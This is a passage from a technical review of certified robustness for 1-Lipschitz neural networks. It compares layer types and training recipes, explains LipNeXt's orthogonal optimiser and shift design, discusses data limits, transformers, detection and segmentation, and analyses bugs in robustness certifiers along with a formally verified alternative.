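|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 | 6 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 54.3 |
| SOC | 27M | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 | 12 | 86.6 | 78.2 | 54.1 |
| LOT | 18M | 77.1 | 64.3 | 36.3 | 2 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 52.2 |
| CPL | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 | – | – | – | – |
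| AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 | – | – | – | – |
| SLL | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 | 12 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 53.3 |
| Cholesky | – | – | – | – | 6 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 53.3 |
| Lipschitz regularisation | – | – | – | – | 12 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 54.2 |
| BRO | – | – | – | – | 12 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |

At radius 108/255, the published results range from 32.1% to 49.0%, while those with the shared recipe range from 52.2% to 54.5%. The two groups contain different methods, but the four that appear in both (Cayley, SOC, LOT and SLL) also move closer together, spanning 15 points in the published results and 2.1 points with the shared recipe. Among these four, Cayley rose from last to first and SLL fell from first to third.

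The two sets of results differ in architecture, loss and training data, so they do not show which change narrowed the gap. The shared architecture also limits how much the methods' results can differ, because all seven networks have the same eight dense layers, which contain about 34 million of the 59 to 83 million parameters. LOT's memory use left room for only two convolutional layers in the main part of the network, compared with twelve for BRO. This may explain part of LOT's 2.3-point deficit, although that is a small deficit for a network with ten fewer of these layers.

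Results for BRO alone show more clearly what the recipe contributes. With a ten-layer network of an older design and ordinary cross-entropy, BRO had a CRA of 29.2% on CIFAR-10 at 108/255. The logit annealing loss raised this to 32.6%. The larger BRONet architecture, trained with a different optimiser, reached 42.5%, and adding generated images raised it to 54.5%. The recipe added 25 points with the same convolutional layer, which is more than the whole range of the published results.

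Other layers show the same effect at 36/255. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* reports a CRA of 64.3% for AOC with one recipe and 75.0% with LiResNet's recipe and extra data. Even without extra data, Prach and colleagues' medium SOC network reached 66.3%, 3.7 points above the published SOC result in the table for a network of similar size.

### How the radius changes the winner

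In the published results, the best method also depends on the radius. AOL's CRA is 13 points higher than SOC's at 108/255 (49.0% against 36.0%) and 1.4 points higher at 36/255, but its clean accuracy is lower (71.6% against 76.3%). Of the six published methods, AOL ranks last in clean accuracy and first in CRA at 108/255.

AOL's lead, which may be partly due to its loss function, has lasted a long time. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reproduces the published results next to its own and notes that AOL still has the highest CRA at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 among networks trained without generated images, but at the expense of clean accuracy and CRA at the other radii. It also reproduces the results with the shared recipe but omits the number of layers, so readers cannot see that LOT had only two layers.

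The best method at 108/255 depends on which published figure for SLL is used. Lai and colleagues give 47.1% for the largest SLL network, while the technical appendix of the 2024 comparison gives 51.3%, which would put SLL ahead of AOL. Both cite the same SLL paper and give the same clean accuracy of 73.3%, but neither explains the difference.

With the shared recipe, the ranking of layers on CIFAR-100 still changes with the radius. BRO leads at 36/255 with 49.1%, Cayley at 72/255 with 37.8% and SOC at 108/255 with 27.8%. Each leads the runner-up by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

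### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A study can attribute a difference in results to the layer only if every method uses the same training images, loss, target radius and architecture, including the number of layers. It must also report results at several radii, because a method can do worse than another at a small radius and better at a large one. Prach and colleagues fixed the depth but reported CRA only at 36/255, while Lai and colleagues reported three radii but let the depth vary.

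The two studies also differed in tuning: Prach and colleagues gave every layer the same search effort and let the settings differ, while Lai and colleagues used the same settings for every layer. Lai and colleagues had chosen the parameters of their loss on a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100 without generated images, and they acknowledge that these may not suit other networks and datasets. Using equal settings may favour some layers over others, as the spread of learning rates in the 2024 search shows, and Lai and colleagues' own layer ranked first in their comparison.

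The computing budget is harder to equalise. Training every network for the same number of epochs gives slower layers more computing time, while training for the same number of hours makes the ranking depend on software and hardware. Boissin and colleagues point out that a more efficient implementation allows larger batches, deeper networks or more training steps on the same hardware. AOC, for example, builds on BCOP but is only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution on large images, so BCOP's poor speed in 2024 is little evidence of what its successors can achieve in 24 hours.

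Neither study reports how much its results vary between random seeds. Prach and colleagues give one figure for each configuration. When long CPL runs failed with numerical errors, they repeated them with new seeds, but the small CPL network on CIFAR-100 still has no valid result for 10 or 24 hours of training. Lai and colleagues report three-run averages for their own results without generated images, but do not say clearly whether the results with the shared recipe are also averages.

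Some of the gaps are probably too small to show which method is better. With the shared recipe, BRO leads Cayley by 0.2 points and Lipschitz regularisation by 0.3 at 108/255. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a CRA of about 54% has a standard error of about 0.5 points from the choice of images alone. Methods tested on the same images share part of that error, but variation between training runs adds to it. In the 2024 comparison, the small CPL network had a CRA of 61.1% on CIFAR-10 after both 2 and 10 hours of training and 64.2% after 24, which suggests that the 10-hour run was unlucky.

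## LipNeXt: scaling 1-Lipschitz networks to ImageNet

Under a shared training recipe, 1-Lipschitz layers differ by only about two points of CRA on CIFAR-10, so a better layer is unlikely to bring a large gain by itself. Hu and colleagues (2026) instead built larger networks. Their LipNeXt networks have up to two billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as BRONet, the strongest earlier 1-Lipschitz network on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). To keep training practical at this size, LipNeXt uses an optimiser that updates orthogonal matrices directly and replaces convolution with a shift of pixel values.

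### Updating an orthogonal matrix directly

Layers such as SOC and BRO turn free parameters into an orthogonal matrix at every training step and backpropagate through the formula. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix W itself. Each update takes three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to W, and multiply it by Wᵀ.
2. Keep only the skew-symmetric part, A = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2.
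3. Replace W with W · exp(−ηA), where η is the step size.

The second step projects the gradient onto the tangent space, the set of directions in which W can start to move while staying orthogonal. The projection removes the symmetric part of WᵀG, which would stretch or shrink vectors, and keeps the skew-symmetric part, which only rotates them. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new W is orthogonal too.

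Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, G has the rows (0.3, −0.5) and (0.1, 0.2), and η is 0.1. An ordinary gradient step gives a matrix with singular values of 0.996 and 0.955. The skew-symmetric part of G has the rows (0, −0.3) and (0.3, 0), so the LipNeXt update rotates W by 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees), and both singular values stay at 1.

Computing an exact matrix exponential is slow, but large networks use small learning rates, so ηA is usually small and a few terms of the exponential's power series suffice. LipNeXt stops after the squared term if the Frobenius norm of ηA (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, after the cubed term if it is below 0.25, and after the fourth-power term if it is below 1. It uses the exact exponential only for larger updates. According to Hu and colleagues, an update therefore needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

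Truncating the series leaves a small error. In the example, the series up to the squared term lengthens every vector by about one part in ten million. If 100,000 updates all made this error, the matrix would lengthen vectors by 1%. A network with 32 blocks that applies three such matrices per block could have a Lipschitz constant of about 2.6 instead of 1. LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition of every matrix at the end of each epoch and sets all singular values back to 1.

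The optimiser also uses Lookahead, which steadies training by regularly averaging the current weights with those from some steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, averaging the identity with a quarter-turn gives a matrix that shrinks every vector to 0.71 of its length. LipNeXt instead sums the skew-symmetric updates made since the earlier matrix, returns to that matrix and applies half the total. On CIFAR-10, removing Lookahead lowered CRA at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.4%, and removing the correction at the end of each epoch lowered it to 72.3%.

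The paper's pseudocode for the full optimiser omits the step that makes the update skew-symmetric, although the paper's formula for a plain gradient step includes it. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would lose orthogonality.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

The update works only for matrices, and no equivalent is known for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring pixels by moving values between them. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel, in equal parts left, right, up and down, and leaves the rest in place. Values that leave the image at one edge re-enter at the opposite one, so the shift only rearranges the numbers and preserves all distances.

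A LipNeXt block computes

σ(M · Rᵀ · S(R · (x + p)) + b),

where S is the shift, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, σ is the activation, b is a fixed vector, and p is a learned number for each position in the image. Without S, the matrices R and Rᵀ would cancel. With it, R determines which combinations of channels move. The combined step RᵀSR is itself an orthogonal convolution with a cross-shaped 3 × 3 kernel made of five projections, much like the pieces from which BCOP builds its kernels. The network is convolution-free only in the sense that it never has to store or apply such a kernel.

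Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem about convolutions that filter each channel separately and wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, so the convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

The theorem is false for filters as large as the image. On a circular signal of four values, the filter (½, ½, ½, −½) preserves distances because it has norm 1 and is perpendicular to all its shifted copies. The proof correctly shows that the squared weights sum to 1 and that the weights sum to 1 or −1, but it assumes without justification that the non-zero weights are all equal.

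A shorter argument proves the result for the small filters used in practice. Suppose a filter has at least two non-zero weights, and let a be the first and b the last. If we shift a copy of the filter until only a and b overlap, the inner product of the two copies is ab. This is not zero, so the filter is not perpendicular to its copy and the convolution cannot preserve distances. The image must be large enough that the copies do not also overlap on the other side.

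Removing the shift, which mixes information between pixels, reduced CRA on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels reduced it to 67.4%, perhaps because no channel then keeps its original position. The learned numbers p also encode each pixel's position. Wrapping around did better than padding with zeros when p was included (73.2% against 72.6%), but slightly worse without it (72.1% against 72.4%), even though zero padding loses values at the edges.

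The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. It is 1-Lipschitz, preserves gradient norms, and is as expressive as MaxMin at β = 0.5. The default of β = 0.75 gave a CRA of 73.2%, compared with 72.9% at 0.5, 72.5% at 1 and 72.7% for MaxMin. Hu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so these gaps may be due to chance.

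### Results on ImageNet

The table gives ImageNet accuracies in per cent. LipNeXt has a separate network for each radius, trained with radii up to 1.5 times the test radius. LiResNet++ is LiResNet with CHORD layers.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean (radius 1) | CRA, radius 1 | Clean (36/255) | CRA, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 18.8 | 14.2 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
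| LiResNet++ | 83M | Yes | – | – | 49.0 | 38.3 |
| BRONet | 86M | No | – | – | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | – | – | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 40.2 | 21.1 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 41.0 | 22.4 | 57.0 | 41.2 |

When neither network is trained on generated images, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt beats BRONet by 3.6 points in certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Adding generated images alone brings BRONet, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters, within half a point of LipNeXt. LipNeXt has a larger lead in clean accuracy, at 4.7 points over the better of the two BRONets.

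Radius 1 is a much harder test. At the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over the image changes each value by 0.66 of a brightness level, about as much as a perturbation of length 36/255 does on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt more than doubled LiResNet's clean accuracy at this radius and raised CRA by 8.2 points. But only 55% of its correct predictions had a certificate, compared with 76% for LiResNet, so most of the additional correct predictions were not certified.

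The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per epoch on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt can also train with 16-bit numbers, whereas LiResNet sometimes failed at that precision and BRONet needs complex numbers for its Fourier transforms. The next section discusses the risks of 16-bit numbers for certificates.

The ImageNet comparison does not separate the effect of LipNeXt's architecture from that of its size, since the other networks are far smaller. Results on smaller datasets suggest that the architecture helps too. On TinyImageNet, a LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters had a CRA of 32.0%, compared with 29.0% for a slightly larger BRONet and 23.2% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters.

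### Width, depth and overfitting

To measure the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained networks on 400 of the ImageNet classes. The table gives clean accuracy and CRA at radius 1, in per cent. The first group varies the width (the number of channels) at 32 blocks, the second varies the number of blocks at width 2048, and the third keeps the total number of parameters at one billion.

| Group | Blocks | Width | Clean | CRA |
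|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width varies | 32 | 1024 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| | 32 | 1456 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| | 32 | 2048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| | 32 | 2896 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| | 32 | 4096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| Blocks vary | 8 | 2048 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| | 16 | 2048 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| | 32 | 2048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| | 64 | 2048 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| | 128 | 2048 | 47.5 | 26.8 |
| One billion parameters | 8 | 8192 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| | 16 | 5792 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
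| | 32 | 4096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| | 64 | 2896 | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| | 128 | 2048 | 50.1 | 28.9 |

Each increase in width doubles the number of parameters and adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of CRA, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth seems to stop helping at about 64 blocks, but the evidence is inconsistent. The network with 128 blocks and a width of 2048 appears in both the second and third groups, with a CRA of 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other. The paper does not explain the difference, which is larger than most gaps between neighbouring rows. If the higher figure is right, CRA was still rising at 128 blocks.

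On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, larger networks ran into robust overfitting: clean accuracy kept rising with size, but CRA eventually fell.

| Network | Generated images | Clean | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 72/255 | CRA, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68M | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 64M | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256M | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
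| BRONet, 68M | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256M | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, 512M | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, quadrupling the number of parameters raised CRA by 2.0 points at the smallest radius but lowered it by 2.6 points at the largest. CRA rose with network size at every radius when generated images were used, but doubling the network added only 0.9 points of CRA at 108/255, compared with 4.5 points of clean accuracy.

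### Certified accuracy and the amount of data

Robust overfitting suggests that 1-Lipschitz networks are limited more by data than by capacity. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested this by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs on the smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the data added about five points of CRA at 36/255. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, CRA followed an S-shaped curve as the data grew. It stayed flat while the network was close to guessing, rose steadily with each doubling, and flattened again near 100%. More computation on the same data helped much less than more data did.

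The networks had enough capacity to fit the existing images. After 3,000 epochs without data augmentation, a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network reached almost perfect CRA on the CIFAR-10 training set, even at radius 1, but its CRA on the test set was much lower.

Prach and Lampert also proved that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. In their construction, each input has many coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1, plus one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can label every input correctly using the tiny coordinate alone. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier must use the large ones. The label is a fixed but arbitrary function of the large coordinates, so knowing the labels of some combinations doesn't help predict the others. With 22 large coordinates, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and a training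 set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them. Average robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%, because the classifier does no better than chance on the combinations it hasn't seen.

CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 perpendicular directions along which the images vary most. Only 2% of the variation was left, yet an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly. A 1-Lipschitz network had a CRA of 9%, no better than guessing. Ordinary networks can therefore use faint patterns that a certified network can't rely on, because an attacker could erase them.

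Generated images can partly substitute for real ones. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues trained four kinds of certified network on mixtures of 30% real and 70% generated images. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the CRA of their largest LOT network rose from 64.4% to 68.9% with one million generated images, but only to 69.0% with ten million. The largest GloRo network rose from 65.2% to 68.1% with either amount. Networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy gained more, which is consistent with the extra images reducing overfitting.

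These gains are well below five points per doubling of the training set. Adding a million generated images to CIFAR-10 doubles the training set about 4.4 times, which at that rate would add 22 points, but the carefully tuned LiResNet++ gained about nine. Generated images may be less varied than real ones, and Prach and Lampert found that the gains also shrink if the network does not grow with the data.

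### Smoothing and adversarial training

The table compares LipNeXt with other defences on CIFAR-10. The figures in the second column are based on different threat models and different kinds of evidence, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Method | Accuracy | Threat model | Guarantee | Network runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 512M | 81.7%, certified | ℓ2, 36/255 | Deterministic | 1 |
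| LiResNet++ | 69.5%, certified | ℓ2, 0.25 | Deterministic | 1 |
| Randomised smoothing (2019) | 61.0%, certified | ℓ2, 0.25 | Statistical | Thousands |
| SortNet with generated images (2023) | 41.8%, certified | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Deterministic | 1 |
| Adversarial training (2024) | 74%, under attack | ℓ∞ | None | 1 |

The paper on LiResNet++ lists results for both LiResNet++ and randomised smoothing at the same radii. LiResNet++ leads by 8.5 points at radius 0.25, 9.2 at 0.5 and 13.1 at 1.0. But the smoothing results date from 2019, and researchers have since improved the method by using diffusion models to remove the added noise before classification.

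In an appendix to the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues object that smoothing's certificates can be wrong, typically with a probability of up to 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. They also object that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, so most studies test it on at most 1,000 images. The appendix gives no accuracy figures for smoothing on ImageNet, so the paper does not show whether a CRA of 22.4% at radius 1 is competitive with smoothing.

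Prach and Lampert note that the 74% adversarial training result comes from work that uses ℓ∞ perturbations. If the budget is the usual 8/255, the most comparable certified figure in the table is SortNet's 41.8%. LipNeXt's 81.7% is not evidence that it is more robust, because its ℓ2 radius guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ perturbations up to about a twelfth of that budget.

Adversarial training is also running into limits of scale. According to Brau and colleagues, the 74% network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. The study behind it predicts that accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

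### Attention and transformers

LipNeXt follows LiResNet in its overall layout and takes the idea of a simple mixing step from transformer-style designs. It leaves out attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different positions. Attention represents each position by a vector, called a token. For each token, it takes the dot product with every token, turns the results into weights with the softmax function, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. (In practice, learned matrices transform the tokens first.)

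Dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant that covers all inputs. Suppose there are three tokens that are single numbers, 0, a and −a. All the dot products with the first token are zero, so the three weights are equal and the output for that token is zero. If the first token changes from 0 to a small number δ, its dot products with the other two become δa and −δa. The weight then shifts towards a, and the output changes by about (2a² + 1)/3 times δ. This factor is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, and it grows without limit as a increases. It does so because attention multiplies the tokens by weights that also depend on the tokens. Luo and colleagues show that the softmax on its own has a Lipschitz constant of ½.

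One remedy replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between transformed tokens. Brau and colleagues explain that this makes attention Lipschitz, but that the bound gets worse as the sequence grows. LipsFormer, a vision transformer from 2023, uses a scaled cosine similarity instead. It also replaces the usual layer normalisation, which can amplify a perturbation without limit when a token's entries are almost equal.

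*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows that a small Lipschitz constant can reduce accuracy. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare's text reached 60% validation accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. On internet text, a transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached only 21%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which would make any certified radius practically zero. However, the enforced bounds made training stable without layer normalisation and other common safeguards.

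Some recent work does aim at certificates. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites both a transformer with 1-Lipschitz self-attention and LipShiFT, a 2025 vision transformer that, like LipNeXt, is based on shifts. Still, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Detection, segmentation and text

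An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names its class. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SSD, a standard detector, from 1-Lipschitz parts, using orthogonalised kernels, GroupSort activations and a pooling layer that takes the Euclidean norm of each window. One overlapping pooling layer kept a Lipschitz constant of 3, and they left the part that computes the boxes unconstrained because it is unclear how well Lipschitz networks can perform regression. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the outputs of the convolutions, which improves accuracy but increases the Lipschitz constant.

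The table gives mean average precision in per cent, which is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. The "vanishing" attack tries to make the detector miss objects.

| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | Detector | Clean | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes | Vanishing attack |
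|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, 3.0 | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI, 1.0 | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| LARD, 1.0 | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

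On KITTI (street scenes) and LARD (airport runways), the constraints lowered clean precision by at most three points and improved robustness considerably. On Pascal VOC, which has 20 kinds of everyday object, LipSSD lost 22 points. Lébé and colleagues suggest that a backbone already trained on ImageNet might close this gap, but the orthogonality constraints rule out the usual pretrained weights.

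They also combined SLipSSD with adversarial training on Pascal VOC. At a budget of 5.0, the combination was slightly worse than adversarially trained SSD against the two attacks used in training, but better against the other four, by up to 15 points. Training a LipSSD takes about twice as long as training an SSD, but the trained detector runs at the same speed. These detectors have no certificates, so stronger attacks may lower the scores. Certifying a detector is difficult because the number of boxes varies and a later step discards overlapping boxes.

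Semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, is easier to certify because the output has a fixed form. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), by Massena and colleagues, claims the first certified segmentation fast enough for real-time use. According to the paper, smoothing gives better results when it can run the network many times or use diffusion models. The paper places its method and smoothing at opposite ends of a trade-off between performance and computation at inference.

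For text, a Euclidean radius makes little sense, since an attacker changes whole characters or words. Brau and colleagues describe work from 2025 that measures the distance between two texts by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The work extends this edit distance so that the Lipschitz constant of each layer can be bounded with respect to it. One run of the network then certifies that the prediction survives a given number of edits anywhere in the text.

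## When the certificate itself is wrong

A robustness certificate is a theorem about real numbers, but a program computes it from rounded weights. If the program contains a bug or rounds in the wrong direction, it can certify predictions that an attacker can change. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three such faults in the reference code for GloRo, then wrote their own certifier and proved it correct.

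### How an ordinary network passed as robust

GloRo's code estimates the norm of every layer except the last by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by WᵀW and rescales it in each round. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divides by the vector's length plus 10⁻⁹. This addition makes no difference with ordinary weights. But if a layer has a norm of 10⁻⁵, the multiplication shrinks a vector of length 1 to a length of 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ then gives a length of about 0.09 instead of 1, and further rounds shrink the vector again. In a toy network with this norm, the code's estimate was about 6% too low.

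Tobler and colleagues exploited the bug with an undefended MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes cancel, so the true Lipschitz constant stays practically the same. But 17 halvings reduce a norm of 1 to about 0.000008, and the code's estimates are too small in that range.

The code then reported that the network classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most 13% of the test images can have had robust predictions. (Brau and colleagues write that the share with adversarial examples was greater than 98.42%, but it was about 87%.)

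Someone could publish such a network as both accurate and robust, and anyone who checked it with GloRo's code would get the same false result.

### Tied scores and vanishing numbers

Another bug affects the abstain score. The score should account for every class except the predicted one, but the code leaves out every class with the highest score. In the earlier example, suppose cat and dog both score 3.0 and ship scores 2.4. The image lies exactly on a decision boundary, so no certificate is possible. The correct abstain score at radius 0.141 is 3.40, which comes from dog. The code ignores dog, gets 2.96 from ship, and certifies "cat".

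If all the scores are equal, the code certifies the prediction at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs this way for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Exact ties are rare among ordinary images, so this bug should hardly affect published accuracies.

The third fault comes from floating-point arithmetic, which rounds extremely small numbers to zero. In a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the squared weights were about 10⁻⁷⁶, too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. The code therefore computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every prediction at every radius.

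### Norm estimates from below

Even a correct implementation of power iteration is a poor basis for a certificate, because its estimate approaches the spectral norm from below and the errors multiply across layers. If each of ten layers has a true norm of 1.00 and power iteration stops at 0.95, the product of the estimates is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the program overstates every certified radius by about 67%. It would certify a radius of 0.141 for an image whose margin only supports 0.085. With estimates of 0.99, the radius would still be 11% too large.

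The certificate no longer proves that the prediction is safe at the stated radius, although it may still be safe because the product of the norms usually exceeds the network's true Lipschitz constant.

Running more rounds reduces the error, but we still don't know how much remains. For the matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.1, the estimate stays at 1 however many rounds we run if the starting vector points exactly along the second singular direction. A random starting vector will almost never do so, but the closer it is to that direction, the more rounds the estimate takes to approach 3.

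*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. One published formula is an upper bound in theory, but its code evaluates it by power iteration. For one layer the code returned 2.03, which is below the 2.05 that a longer power iteration on the convolution itself had already reached.

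### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues proposed Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above:

1. Replace the matrix W with WᵀW, which squares all its singular values.
2. Do this t times in total, each time using the latest matrix.
3. Compute the Frobenius norm of the result.
4. Take the 2ᵗ-th root.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest of them. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, so the bound tightens quickly. For singular values of 3, 1 and 0.1, the bound is 3.16 with no steps, 3.009 after one and 3.00006 after two. If the two largest values are 3 and 2.9, six steps give 3.0003, while ten rounds of power iteration gave 2.98. Stopping early makes the certified radius too small, which is safe.

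After seven steps, a singular value of 3 would become 3¹²⁸, or about 10⁶¹, too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. The algorithm therefore divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm at each step and corrects for this scaling at the end.

The Gram iteration bound tightens most slowly for orthogonal matrices, because their singular values are all equal and none comes to dominate. For a 128 × 128 orthogonal matrix, the bound is 11.3 at the start, 1.08 after five steps and 1.001 after eleven.

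Each step of Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, this takes about 500 times as many multiplications as a round of power iteration, but Gram iteration needs far fewer steps. On random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, it always converged in under 15 steps, while power iteration sometimes needed up to 5,000 rounds.

For a convolution, the algorithm works on the small matrices at all frequencies in parallel and takes the largest result. Bounding the 18-layer ResNet took 0.04 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for computing all singular values, and the two bounds agreed. The proof assumes circular padding. *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (Delattre, 2025) also covers convolutions with zero padding and with strides.

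### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer specifies what each part of the program requires and guarantees, and the verifier checks that the code meets this specification for every possible input. The main guarantee is that if the certifier accepts a network's output scores at radius e, then for any input that produces those scores, no other input within ℓ2 distance e gets a different prediction.

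The certifier uses the same pairwise constants as GloRo, but computes them with norm bounds from Gram iteration. It accepts a prediction only if the predicted class's score exceeds every other class's score by strictly more than e times the constant for that pair, so it rejects ties.

To avoid floating-point errors, the program calculates with exact fractions. These would soon become unmanageably long, so each Gram step cuts off the entries after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. For square roots, the program uses Heron's method, which approaches the answer from above. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

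The table shows results for three networks trained with GloRo's method. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last column gives the time to compute the Lipschitz bounds on a 2021 laptop.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | ℓ2 radius | Clean | CRA, GloRo's code | CRA, verified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.41 | 95.40 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12 | 0.25 | 89.1 | 79.57 | 79.54 | 20 minutes |
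| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 36.17 | 35.95 | 19 hours |

The program computes the bounds once per network, and certifying each prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds. The two CRA columns differ by at most 0.22 points, so GloRo's code was nearly right for these networks. Its errors become large only for unusual weights, such as those an attacker might choose.

The first layer probably causes the jump from 20 minutes to 19 hours. Its matrix W has one column per input value, so WᵀW has 784 rows and columns for Fashion-MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Matrix multiplication takes time proportional to the cube of the size, so the CIFAR-10 steps are about 60 times slower. Starting from the transpose of W, which has the same norm, would give a 512 × 512 matrix for CIFAR-10 and reduce the multiplications in the later steps by a factor of about 216.

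The certifier accepts only dense ReLU networks without biases, which explains the low CRA on CIFAR-10. The best convolutional networks reach about 80% at this radius, but their certificates have no such proof. Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be easy to add and think convolutions may be possible.

### Errors in published layers

A certificate can be wrong even when the norm bound is correct, if another part of the network stretches its input. While testing Orthogonium, Boissin and colleagues found such an error in HouseHolder, an activation that Singla and Feizi had used in 2022. The original version lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. Ten such activations could multiply a network's Lipschitz constant by 32, and a certificate computed with a constant of 1 would overstate the radius by the same factor. Boissin and colleagues corrected the factor in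 their library but did not recompute any published certificates.

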